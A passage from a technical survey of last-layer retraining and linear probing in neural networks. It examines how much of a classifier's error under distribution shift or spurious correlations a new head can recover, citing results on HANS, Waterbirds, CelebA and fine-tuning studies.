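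A short calculation shows how much accuracy a probe gains from being scored on the points it was fitted to. HANS has 30,000 pairs and each feature vector has 768 entries, a ratio of h = 768/30,000 = 0.0256. Suppose a probe fits random labels of −1 and +1 by least squares. Each point's own label shifts its fitted score in the right direction by h on average, while the other labels add noise with a standard deviation of √(h(1 − h)) = 0.158. The shift is 0.162 standard deviations, so the probe classifies 56.4% of the points correctly. The published controls for HANS lie between 55.9% and 56.3%. The same reasoning for three classes and the roughly 9,800 pairs in MNLI's validation set gives about 48%, and the published values run from 47.7% to 48.5%.

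Those controls are very unlikely to have used held-out data, but the scores with the real labels may have. On MNLI itself, BERT's probe is two points worse than the original head. A boundary fitted to 9,800 points and scored on the same points should beat the original head, whereas a probe scored on new points could easily lose two points because it was fitted to a limited sample. The paper's text doesn't settle the question. It refers to accuracy on held-out data when it defines separability, but later mentions that finding the boundaries requires the full dataset. Possibly only the shuffled control was fitted and scored on the same points.

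If all the probes were scored on the same points they were fitted to, their accuracy would be inflated, but by far less than the gaps of 31 points on HANS and 24 points on the pairs with "and false is not true". For two bell-shaped classes as separable as those of HANS, fitting and scoring on the same 30,000 points inflates accuracy by about half a point. For a dataset the size of MNLI's validation set, with accuracy near 80%, the inflation is closer to four points. Scoring this way would also make the shuffled column useless as a baseline.

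### What could the probes have learned?

The bigger doubt about HANS would remain even with a proper split. HANS consists of sentence pairs made by filling patterns with different nouns and verbs. In one pattern, "The senator near the lawyer danced" is paired with the hypothesis "The lawyer danced", and the label is non-entailment whichever nouns replace "senator" and "lawyer". A probe that recognises the pattern can predict the label without comparing the two sentences, and a random split puts every pattern in both the training and test sets.

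Shuffled labels can't detect this, for the same reason that they can't detect near-copies. Hewitt and Liang's control task could, by giving each *pattern* one random label and measuring how well a probe learns those labels. Another check is to fit the probe on some patterns and test it on the rest. Without either check, 95.6% shows only that BERT's features distinguish the HANS patterns well enough for a linear rule to separate them into two groups, though it may mean more.

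Delbari and Pilehvar offer some evidence that separability on HANS reflects more than sentence patterns. They trained BERT on between 5% and 100% of MNLI and found that separability on HANS rose with MNLI accuracy. Probes at intervals during training showed the same trend. Learning inference somehow made the HANS classes easier to separate, but fine-tuning might also have made sentence structure easier to read in general, which would help a probe that identifies patterns. A probe on BERT before any fine-tuning would have shown how separable the classes were to begin with.

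The numerical test raises a similar doubt. In the paper's examples, the neutral pair has "less than" in the premise, and the other two pairs have "more than" in the hypothesis. If that were the rule throughout, a probe could identify every neutral pair from the position of the comparison. With equal classes, this alone would give only about 67% accuracy, so the probe must use something else to reach 97.4%, which might be arithmetic or another regularity of the generator. Either way, it is hard to conclude from the probe's accuracy that a model whose head scores 42.6% understands quantities.

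On SICK, the probe may be learning a labelling convention. One SICK pair has a sentence about a woman wearing a colourful dress and another about a woman taking off a large cloak, and it is labelled neutral. A reader who assumes that both sentences describe the same woman at the same moment would call it a contradiction. If two datasets label such pairs differently, the old head will be wrong under the new convention however good the features are. A new head can fix these errors, so they count as recoverable, but they are not mistakes about language.

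The two stress tests that add an empty phrase to the end of the hypothesis are much better evidence than the record scores. The hypotheses come from MNLI, so they are not built from a few patterns, and the added phrase is the same for all three labels, so it does not reveal the label. BERT's head loses about 25 points with "and true is true" and 28 with "and false is not true", while the probes lose only about 2 points relative to the probe on unaltered MNLI. Here the encoder clearly preserved most of the information it had represented about the original pair, and the head failed to use it. With "and false is not true", RoBERTa's head scores 57.1% and the probe 84.0%. The encoders fine-tuned on SNLI, a similar training set of sentence pairs, show the same kind of gap.

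When the stress test instead repeats "and true is true" five times in the premise, BERT's head still gets 82.3%, leaving no lost accuracy for the probe to recover. The length of the added text evidently does not cause the head's errors.

### A case where the probe fails

Delbari and Pilehvar also report a case where a linear probe did poorly. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases on QQP, a dataset of question pairs, and tested it on PAWS, where both sentences of a pair contain nearly the same words but often mean different things. The head called most pairs paraphrases, although nearly half are not. These errors resemble those on HANS, but the linear probe reached only 61.4%, against 57.2% for shuffled labels, and in the plots the two classes are mixed together inside the region for duplicates.

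For QQP and PAWS, then, the problem is the encoder, or at least no linear head on its output can do much better than the old one. The result also shows that a probe on BERT features can fail even when it has labels to learn from and the features have as many dimensions as before.

Probe results differ sharply between HANS and PAWS, although both test sets are designed so that a model relying on shared words does badly. Delbari and Pilehvar suggest that training on inference teaches an encoder something that training on paraphrases doesn't. The difference could also come from how the test sets were made. HANS repeats a limited set of patterns, while PAWS sentences are much more varied, so a probe that learns patterns would do well on HANS and badly on PAWS. Probing the MNLI-trained encoder on PAWS or holding out patterns in HANS would help to distinguish these explanations.

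### Larger pretrained models

ResNet-50 and BERT are small by current standards and were trained on much less data than later encoders. Newer results suggest that the finding changes in two ways with the later encoders.

On PACS, a new head now has little accuracy left to recover. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) includes results for logistic regression on frozen features from CLIP, an encoder trained to match web images with their captions. A head trained only on the source domains averaged 95.0% accuracy on the unseen domain with CLIP's ViT-B/32 version and 96.7% with the finer-grained ViT-B/16. Rosenfeld and colleagues' source-only heads averaged 83.9% on the same four domains.

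These results don't come from target probes, but they limit how much a target probe could improve accuracy. With ViT-B/32, the source head's error averages 5.0%, including both the part a target probe could recover and the part that would remain. A target probe therefore can't gain 10 points, except perhaps on the hardest of the four domains, where the source head still misclassifies 13% of images. Web images include many paintings, cartoons and sketches, so the shifted domains are probably new only to the head, not to the encoder. This makes PACS a poor dataset for studying how encoders perform on unfamiliar kinds of images.

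The experiment closest to a target probe on modern language models had mixed results. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten OLMo, Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, represent true and false statements differently. They altered each statement by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging the word order, negating it, or translating it into French or Spanish. For each altered set, they trained new probes and tested them on held-out statements from that set. Earlier studies had mostly trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another.

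Haller and colleagues measured separability by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. They measured distance from the training data by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on a set of simple factual statements, using a linear probe, a nonlinear probe and the model's own answers when asked whether each statement was true. All three started with an AUC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity increased. The slope was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the nonlinear probe and −0.64 for the model's answers.

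Both the features and the answers deteriorate under shift, but the answers deteriorate faster, so a good linear probe would recover some of the lost performance. On this task, a shift increases both the error a probe could recover and the error that would remain, whereas in the stress tests for BERT the probes' performance barely fell. The slopes rank the methods, but they are not percentage points and don't measure how much of the loss a new head would repair. Haller and colleagues report each probe at the model's best layer, so the result can't simply reflect a bad choice of layer. Restricting the test to exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form didn't flatten the decline.

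Some of the decline may not come from the encoder. Enough typos make a statement unreadable to anyone, and machine translation can change its meaning. Haller and colleagues chose alterations meant to preserve meaning, but they acknowledge that not all of them are natural. Larger scale did not prevent the decline in their data. With the nonlinear probe, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest decline (−1.53), and Gemma 3 4B had the flattest (−0.07).

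Negation was an exception to the decline. Earlier researchers had found that a nonlinear truth probe trained on ordinary statements fails on negated ones. When Haller and colleagues trained a new nonlinear probe on the negated statements, it separated true from false as well as it had for ordinary statements, so the earlier failure came from the old probe's decision boundary rather than a gap in what the model represents. With typos and translations, training a new probe did not restore the original separability, even when the probe was nonlinear.

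## What does last-layer retraining show when training data contain spurious cues?

Datasets with a known spurious cue allow a more controlled test than new domains do. The experimenter knows which cue misled the old head and can make that cue uninformative in the new head's training data, for example by showing waterbirds and landbirds equally often over water. If the new head then does well on every combination of class and cue, the features must carry class information that doesn't depend on the cue.

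### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of last-layer retraining *Deep Feature Reweighting*. It works as follows:

1. Train the encoder and head together by ERM on the full training set, spurious correlation included. This step needs no group labels.
2. Take labelled held-out data and balance the groups, by keeping every example of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each of the others.
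3. Discard the old head, compute the last-layer features of the balanced set, and rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. This penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and it sets many of them to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the balancing and fitting for ten random subsets and average the ten sets of weights.

The penalty raises worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, where the new head has 2,048 features and only about 500 images to learn from. On CelebA, a single fit reached about 85%, and averaging three fits raised this to 88.6%.

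CelebA contains celebrity portraits, which the classifier must sort by whether the person has blond hair. Gender is the spurious cue, because blond men make up only 1% of the data. The method was also tested on two text datasets. In MultiNLI (the MNLI sentence pairs again), negation words such as "never" are associated with contradictions, and in CivilComments, mentions of a gender, race or religion are associated with toxic comments. The encoders were ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Group DRO, in the last column, is Sagawa and colleagues' method. It trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group and needs a group label for every training example.

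| Dataset | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Mean, old head | Mean, new head | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 69.9% |

On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer cuts the worst group's error from 25.1% to 7.1%, so a better last layer can remove at least 18 percentage points of that error. Mean accuracy falls because Kirichenko and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, where the background matches the bird in 95% of images. A last layer that ignores the background loses a cue that is usually correct under this weighting.

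Last-layer retraining yields a much smaller gain on MultiNLI, and the retrained model still misclassifies a quarter of the worst group. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 3 points higher, so training the network differently can avoid some of that error.

The old head's accuracy also depends heavily on training settings that have little effect on the new head's. Across eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation on Waterbirds, the old heads' worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, while the new heads' stayed between 88.0% and 93.1%. BERT showed the same pattern on HANS across random seeds.

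### Did the encoder learn the core cue?

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the original head, without retraining it, on Waterbirds images with the background replaced by plain grey. They trained one network on the usual data and another on data with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. On ordinary test images, their worst-group accuracies were 73.8% and 38.4%. With grey backgrounds, they were 93.7% and 94%, nearly as good as the 95.5% of a network trained on grey-background images.

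So even the network that seemed to classify backgrounds had learned to recognise the birds, and its head already gave the bird some weight. The errors seem to arise because the score for a full image is roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a waterbird adds 2 to the waterbird score and a land background subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the prediction is wrong. The same head classifies the bird correctly when the background is removed, and a new head that halves the background's weight classifies the full image correctly.

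The result also holds with the roles reversed, so it evidently isn't only due to networks relying more on backgrounds than on birds. A network trained to classify the background, with the bird as a perfectly correlated spurious cue, had a worst-group accuracy of 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on images with the bird removed.

In a further experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the encoder's training data and used them only to fit the new head. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds, from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments. In the encoder's CivilComments training data, every toxic comment mentioned one of the listed identities and no harmless comment did.

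On CelebA, an encoder that had not trained on the blond men even beat one that had (89.0% against 80.7%) when both new heads learned from training images. An encoder produces different features for images it has trained on than for new ones, so a head fitted to those images faces another small shift at test time. The method therefore uses held-out data, whereas Menon and colleagues (2020) had earlier retrained the head or corrected its threshold on training data.

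The encoders in these experiments had been pretrained on other data and might have learned to represent birds and hair from it. To test a network without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used *Dominoes*, images made of two stacked halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious cue. The bottom half defines the class and shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. They trained a small network from random weights, then fitted a new head to a balanced set.

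When the top half matched the class in 99% or 95% of the training images, the new head classified the bottom half almost as well as a network trained without the spurious cue. When it matched in all of them, the old head got every image in the worst group wrong. The new head's results then depended on the bottom half:

- With digits at the bottom, it reached about 99%. A baseline encoder, trained only on the 0s and 1s, allowed 92.5%.
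- With clothing, it did about as well as the baseline's 92.1%, so the high score is no evidence that the encoder had learned anything about clothing from its own training.
- With vehicles, it was close to the baseline's 61.4%, where guessing gives 50%.

A perfectly correlated cue that is much simpler than the core cue can thus prevent the network from learning the core cue. When the correlation is perfect, an encoder that represents a 1 can fit the training labels as well as one that represents a car.

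The same researchers also coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the class with 99.5% reliability. A small network had a worst-group accuracy of 0% with its old head and 80.4% with the new one, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on uncorrelated colours. They give no comparison with an untrained network. Even a linear classifier on raw pixels recognises most handwritten digits, so it's hard to tell how much of the 80.4% comes from training.

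### How much comes from pretraining?

For the two photographic datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues did make such comparisons. The table gives worst-group accuracy with a new head in each case:

| How the encoder was trained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| On ImageNet, then on the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| On ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| On the dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the accuracy comes from pretraining. The training set is too small to learn good features from scratch, and ImageNet contains many birds, so an encoder that has never been trained on Waterbirds comes within about 4 points of the full method. Izmailov and colleagues found the same with ConvNeXt, a larger convolutional network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, including many of the Waterbirds species. It reached 94% before any training on Waterbirds and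 94.3% afterwards. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning.

CelebA is better evidence that ERM learns core features despite a spurious cue. Training on CelebA alone gives 85.0%, and adding this training to pretraining improves the result by 15 points.

Izmailov and colleagues used last-layer retraining to find out why methods such as Group DRO beat ERM. If these methods learn better features, they should still beat ERM after every encoder gets a new head. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 68.8% and Group DRO 90.6% before retraining, and 91.1% and 90.0% after. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no group-robust method beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 points after retraining.

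They also found that retraining didn't improve the best Group DRO networks, whose heads were apparently close to optimal already. (The satellite images were an exception, but the held-out images were newer than the training set, so the new head also adapted to a change over time.) Group DRO's advantage on these datasets therefore comes mostly from a better head, even though it trains the whole network.

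The choice of network and pretraining mattered more than the training method. On every image dataset except the X-rays, networks with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. On the X-rays, retraining often brought no improvement. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the original last layer already weighted the features correctly.

### Stylised and corrupted images

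Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the head of a standard ImageNet network to make it depend less on texture. They used Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the texture of each photograph with that of a painting while mostly preserving the shapes. Retraining on a mixture of original and stylised images raised accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C from 39.8% to only 40.7%. Retraining on stylised images alone lowered it from 39.8% to 36.7%.

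The result shows only that at least one linear head reaches 40.7% on corrupted images. It does not show that the other 59% of the error comes from the features, because the new head learned from *stylised* images, which gave it no information about where the features of blurred or noisy images lie.

Training the whole network on the same mixture gave 45.7%. The encoder can evidently learn something from stylised images that helps with corruption and that a new head trained only on those images can't provide. This comparison doesn't show whether a head trained on corrupted images could close the gap.

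Retraining the last layer moderately reduced the network's reliance on texture. On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, the network's predictions matched the shape in 21.4% of cases with the original head and 34.0% with a head retrained on stylised images. For a network trained entirely on stylised images, the figure was 81.4%. Results for backgrounds were similar. Retraining the head on images with randomly swapped backgrounds reduced the share of predictions on such images that matched the background's class from 14.8% to 11.2%.

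### Patches on skin lesions

High worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the new head ignores the spurious cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them. The researchers pasted patches into some images of malignant lesions so that they had all four groups for retraining and testing.

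| Group | Old head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under the old head. After retraining, the lowest accuracy is 77.7%, for benign lesions without a patch, so the gain by the usual definition is 13 points rather than 21.

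The old head's errors also don't seem to come from the patch. If the head treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, it should be less accurate on malignant lesions with patches than on those without, but the two accuracies are almost equal. A simpler explanation is that only 12% of the training images were malignant, which biased the head against predicting that class. Retraining on equal numbers of benign and malignant images then moved the boundary, improving accuracy on malignant lesions but reducing it on benign ones.

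The new head seems to use the patches. They raise its accuracy by 18 points on benign lesions and by 13 on malignant ones. All the patches on malignant lesions were pasted in, in both the retraining and test sets, so the head may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. Lesions photographed with a patch could also be easier cases, but this would not explain why the advantage for malignant lesions appeared only after retraining.

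Le and colleagues looked for the cause with heat maps of the image regions that contribute most to a prediction. In some images the patch still contributed after retraining, although less than the lesion. They also examined individual features. Some responded only to lesions. Others responded only to patches or the edge of the image, and the new head gave many of these a weight of zero. The new head kept some of the features that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion when there wasn't.

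A linear head can sometimes use a mixed feature. If one feature measures lesion plus patch and another measures patch alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves the lesion. This doesn't work if the lesion's contribution disappears whenever a patch is present, which is roughly what the heat maps show for the example in the paper. Le and colleagues leave open whether the encoder or the logistic regression is at fault, and they caution that heat maps can be inaccurate.

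The retraining set had only 240 images, 60 per group, which makes the question harder to settle. The fit set all but about 80 of the 2,048 feature weights to zero, and with more images the new head might have found a better combination of features.

### Noisy labels and weakly learned cues

The core cue in Waterbirds determines the label exactly, while the background disagrees with the label in 5% of the training images. In many real datasets the label is less reliable. For example, doctors may disagree about a diagnosis, while the hospital's name appears on every scan. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) argue in *Freeze then Train* that ERM learns the core features well only if they predict the training labels with less noise than the spurious features do.

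A small regression model shows why. Let the label y be the core cue plus noise with variance η_core². In training, let the spurious cue be y plus independent noise with variance η_spu². If the network gives weight a to the core cue and 1 − a to the spurious one, its error is

−a·ε_core + (1 − a)·ε_spu

where the two ε terms are the noises. The variance of this error is a²η_core² + (1 − a)²η_spu², and the weight that minimises it is

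a = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

ERM thus uses both cues and gives more weight to the less noisy one. For example, a is 0.8 if the core noise has half the standard deviation of the spurious noise, and 0.2 if it has twice the standard deviation.

Suppose the encoder produces only this one mixture as a feature, and the spurious cue becomes pure noise in the target. A new head can rescale the feature but can't separate its parts. In the first case, restoring the core cue to full weight means multiplying the feature by 1.25, which gives the noise a weight of 0.25. In the second case, it means multiplying by 5, which gives the noise a weight of 4. The best new head in the second case would use a smaller multiplier to limit the noise, but its error would still be high.

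Ye and colleagues prove related results for two-layer linear networks with several features and unlimited training data. When the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after retraining approaches at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the lowest possible error, or 1.25 times in the first case. When the core noise is larger, they prove a lower bound that increases with the same ratio.

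To test this on real networks, they flipped some of the labels and compared retraining the last layer on an ERM-trained encoder with retraining it on the original pretrained encoder. On Dominoes, ERM training improved the result by up to 6.7 points when the core cue was less noisy, but reduced it by up to 12 points as the core noise increased. On Waterbirds, a gain of 1.8 points in the worst group became a loss of 5.5 when 10% of the labels were wrong. Training was already harmful at 6%, just above the background's error rate of 5%. CelebA fits the theory less well, since training still helped slightly when 10% of the labels were wrong, although the spurious cue was wrong in only about 6% of cases.

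The labels for the new head were noisy as well, so the head itself could have caused the decline. A further comparison makes this unlikely. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds fell from 95.0% to 87.6% for ERM features. For features extracted from the pretrained encoder without any labels, it fell only from 93.2% to 93.1%, although the head learned from equally noisy labels. Most of the damage must have happened in the encoder. (These figures are not comparable with Kirichenko and colleagues', because Ye and colleagues balanced and scored two groups, defined by the spurious cue alone, rather than four.)

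Their remedy, also called Freeze then Train, keeps a quarter of the features from the pretrained encoder and trains the rest by ERM. It reached 92.4% on Waterbirds with 10% noise. It also improved retraining on unseen domains without added noise, from 91.7% to 94.1% on PACS and from 76.6% to 79.4% on Office-Home. The combined network is twice as large as the ERM one, which may account for part of this gain. Still, a different encoder can avoid some of the error that remains after fitting a new head to ERM features.

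Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, raise a related objection about training time. For a small convolutional network, they prove that ERM learns core and spurious features at once, but learns the spurious one faster if it is more strongly correlated with the label. If training stops early enough, the core feature may still be very weak. They also show that IRM, which looks for features that work in every training domain, can't strengthen a feature that ERM has barely learned, though they don't claim that ERM can never learn it.

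Their alternative, FeAT, repeatedly splits the training set into examples the network classifies correctly and examples it misclassifies. It then trains on the misclassified examples to find new features, while preserving accuracy on the others. They tested it on coloured digits whose shape disagreed with the label in 25% of cases and whose colour disagreed in only 10% to 20%. With the encoder frozen and the head trained by IRM, target accuracy was 59.8% with ERM features and 70.6% with FeAT features, close to the 72.0% of a network trained without the colour cue.

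This comparison doesn't show that ERM features separate the target classes less well, because IRM never used target labels. The features may only make a good head harder to find. When Chen and colleagues applied Deep Feature Reweighting to both encoders on real datasets from WILDS, the difference nearly vanished:

| Dataset and measure | ERM features, new head | FeAT features, new head |
|---|---|---|
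| Camelyon17, mean accuracy | 95.1% | 95.3% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| FMoW (satellite images), worst region | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| iWildCam (camera traps), macro F1 | 23.2 | 23.5 |
| Amazon reviews, 10th-percentile reviewer | 48.0% | 49.3% |

The largest gap, 1.6 points on FMoW, is within the variation between runs. On Camelyon17, where the new head was trained on a random split that included the test hospital, ERM with its own head reached only 74.3%. On these datasets, the features ERM failed to learn made little difference to how well a new head performed, although both encoders might be missing the same features.

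Retraining didn't always help. On iWildCam, the ERM network scored 28.2 with an ordinary head, 5 points higher than with the retrained one. On Amazon, the ordinary head was 3 points better. In both datasets, the held-out data come from different cameras or reviewers than the test data, so a head fitted to the held-out data may not suit the test data either.

### Retraining with fewer group labels

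Deep Feature Reweighting requires a held-out set labeled for the spurious cue, so the cue must be known. Balancing the classes alone isn't enough. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the head on class-balanced training data, worst-group accuracy was 74.5% on Waterbirds and 52.9% on CelebA, not much better than with the original heads.

Several researchers have tried to reduce this requirement, including LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), who worked on last-layer retraining with fewer annotations, and Stromberg and colleagues (2024), in *For Robust Worst-Group Accuracy, Ignore Group Annotations*. Later work on the method includes *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), which is about how to weight the loss when fitting the new head, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) by Hill, LaBonte, Zhang and Muthukumar.

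Kirichenko and colleagues describe a follow-up to their work in which Qiu and colleagues (2023) set aside a random part of the training data and fit the new head to it, giving more weight to examples on which the original network has a high loss. They don't need a balanced set, because a network misled by backgrounds tends to have its highest losses on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water.

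Mislabelled examples also have high losses, so this approach could fail when labels are noisy. Ye and colleagues' results with Just Train Twice give some reason for concern. This method trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, a new head on the second network reached 78.6% accuracy in the worst group, 9 points lower than a new head on plain ERM features. But Just Train Twice reweights the examples for the whole network. A reweighted head has far fewer parameters to fit to wrong labels, so its accuracy may drop less.

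## Why does the head fail when the features still separate the classes?

The old head can misplace the boundary for several reasons, and the reason determines which repair will work. The head may give a large weight to a cue that no longer predicts the class. Fine-tuning may have fitted the encoder and head to each other on source inputs only. The shift may have moved or stretched the features of all classes together. A classifier can have more than one of these problems.

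### Too much weight on the wrong cue

Suppose some features record the core cue and others record the spurious one. In a two-class problem such as Waterbirds, the head's score for "waterbird" is then

s(x) = w_core·φ_core(x) + w_spu·φ_spu(x) + b

and the head predicts a waterbird when the score is positive. As described earlier, a land background can outvote the bird in this sum.

Such weights can be the best possible ones for the source. Let φ_core follow a bell curve centred at +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, with variance 1. Let φ_spu be +1 over water and −1 over land, and let it match the bird in 95% of source images. If the classes are equally common and the two cues are independent within each class, the most accurate source head adds the log-odds that each cue provides:

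s = 2φ_core + ln(0.95/0.05)·φ_spu = 2φ_core + 2.94φ_spu

A typical waterbird on land scores 2 − 2.94 = −0.94, so the head calls it a landbird. In a target where half the backgrounds match, the right weight for the background is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The two heads have these error rates:

| Head | Background matches | Background doesn't match | Source average | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source head | 0.7% | 68% | 4% | 34% |
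| Background weight set to 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Setting the weight to zero halves the target error but quadruples the source error, so the source data give no reason to make that change. The error also depends on how noisy the core feature is. If its standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, the core weight would be 8, and the source head would misclassify only 10% of the images with the wrong background.

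Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a real network adds up cues in this way. They compared a Waterbirds network's score for each full test image with its scores for the bird on plain grey and for the background alone. This comparison is the evidence for the rough additivity mentioned earlier, which they call *logit additivity* (a logit is a class score). The bird's score correlated more strongly with the full image's score than the background's did. They show these results in scatter plots, only for Waterbirds, and give no number for the quality of the fit. Waterbirds images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, which may make the two contributions unusually independent.

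For new weights to help, the encoder must represent the cues in different directions as well as additively. If it produced a single feature equal to bird plus background, the scores would still add up, but no head could change the balance between the two. The large gain in worst-group accuracy after retraining is evidence that the encoder represents the cues in different directions.

Removing a cue from an image can be misleading too. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that in the Dominoes images, a blank top half looks more like a 1 than a 0 because it has few white pixels. A grey background might similarly push the score towards one class.

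If the weights are the whole problem, retraining deeper layers should bring no further gain. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained different parts of the network on group-balanced data and measured worst-group accuracy:

| Part retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| Whole network, from scratch | 35.6% | 77.8% |

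The results match the prediction, but a retraining set this small would favour the last layer anyway because it has the fewest weights to fit. If this explanation is right, the last layer needs new weights, fitted to data in which the spurious cue is uninformative. The evidence for it comes from shifts that change the proportions of known groups.

### Fine-tuning the encoder and head together

Engineers usually attach a new head to a pretrained encoder and then train both on the source data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that this can leave the head badly matched to target features. They prove it for a network with two linear layers, f(x) = v·Bx, where the matrix B is the encoder and the vector v is the head. Training minimises the squared error

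L = Σ r_i², where r_i = v·Bx_i − y_i

The gradients for the two layers are

∂L/∂B = 2 Σ r_i v x_iᵀ and ∂L/∂v = 2 Σ r_i Bx_i

Every term in the first gradient ends in a source input x_iᵀ. If a direction u is orthogonal to all the source inputs, then x_iᵀu = 0 for each of them, so (∂L/∂B)u = 0. Gradient descent therefore never changes Bu, the features in that direction, while v changes throughout. Now split a target input into a part p that the source inputs span and a part u orthogonal to them. After fine-tuning, its output is

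v·Bp + v·B₀u

where B₀ is the pretrained encoder. The second term combines the new head with the old features.

In a small example of this effect, each input has two numbers and the correct output is their sum. The pretrained encoder already computes that sum as its only feature, so B₀ = (1, 1) and the correct head is v = 1. The source data contain only the input (1, 0), with output 1.

- With a frozen encoder, training finds v = 1, which is right for every input.
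- With fine-tuning from v = 0, the first entry of B and the head grow together. If the steps are very small, B₁² − v² stays at its initial value of 1. Training stops when B₁v = 1, which gives v ≈ 0.79 and B₁ ≈ 1.27. The second entry of B is still 1, so the output for the target input (0, 1) is 0.79 instead of 1.
- With fine-tuning from v = 1, the error is zero from the start and nothing moves.

The last case suggests a remedy, which is to train the head first with the encoder frozen and fine-tune both afterwards.

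For the general two-layer case, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the target error L_T:

√L_T ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ/√k) · min(a, a²/‖w*‖)/(1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

Here σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the target inputs' second-moment matrix, k is the number of features and w* is the correct overall weight vector. The angle θ measures how far the pretrained features are from the directions missing in the source, the quantity a measures how far the initial head is from the correct one, and ε bounds the error of the pretrained encoder.

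The proof has two cases. If the head gets close to the right one, the features of source inputs must have changed a lot too, and the network gets those inputs wrong. If the head stays far from the right one, the network gets the missing directions wrong. The bound applies at every step of training, so stopping early cannot avoid the error. The bound is uninformative when ε is large, meaning the pretrained features are poor.

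Kumar and colleagues then compared fine-tuning with training only a head on ten real shifts. They call the second method linear probing, but the head learned from *source* labels, so its accuracy doesn't measure how separable the target classes are. Target accuracy was:

| Shift | Fine-tuned network | Frozen encoder, new head |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, sketches to photos, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% |
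| ImageNet to ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-A (unusually difficult photos) | 27.8% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet to sketches | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| Living-17, new kinds of the same animals | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, two sets of everyday images | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| Entity-30, new kinds of the same objects | 60.7% | 63.2% |
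| ImageNet to ImageNetV2, a close replica | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3% | 82.7% |
| Average | 59.3% | 66.2% |

Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on source data, against 82.9% for linear probing, but its target accuracy was 7 points lower. Most of that loss comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On the other seven shifts, fine-tuning was only about 1 point worse on average, and it was better on the two close replicas, as the theory would suggest.

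Training the head first and then fine-tuning gave the best average accuracy, 68.9% on the target and 85.7% on the source. Fine-tuning alone was still less accurate than the frozen encoder, 61.3% versus 67.1%, even when Kumar and colleagues used target test accuracy to choose the learning rate and when to stop training. With a weaker pretrained encoder on Living-17, however, fine-tuning beat the frozen encoder, 71% to 66%.

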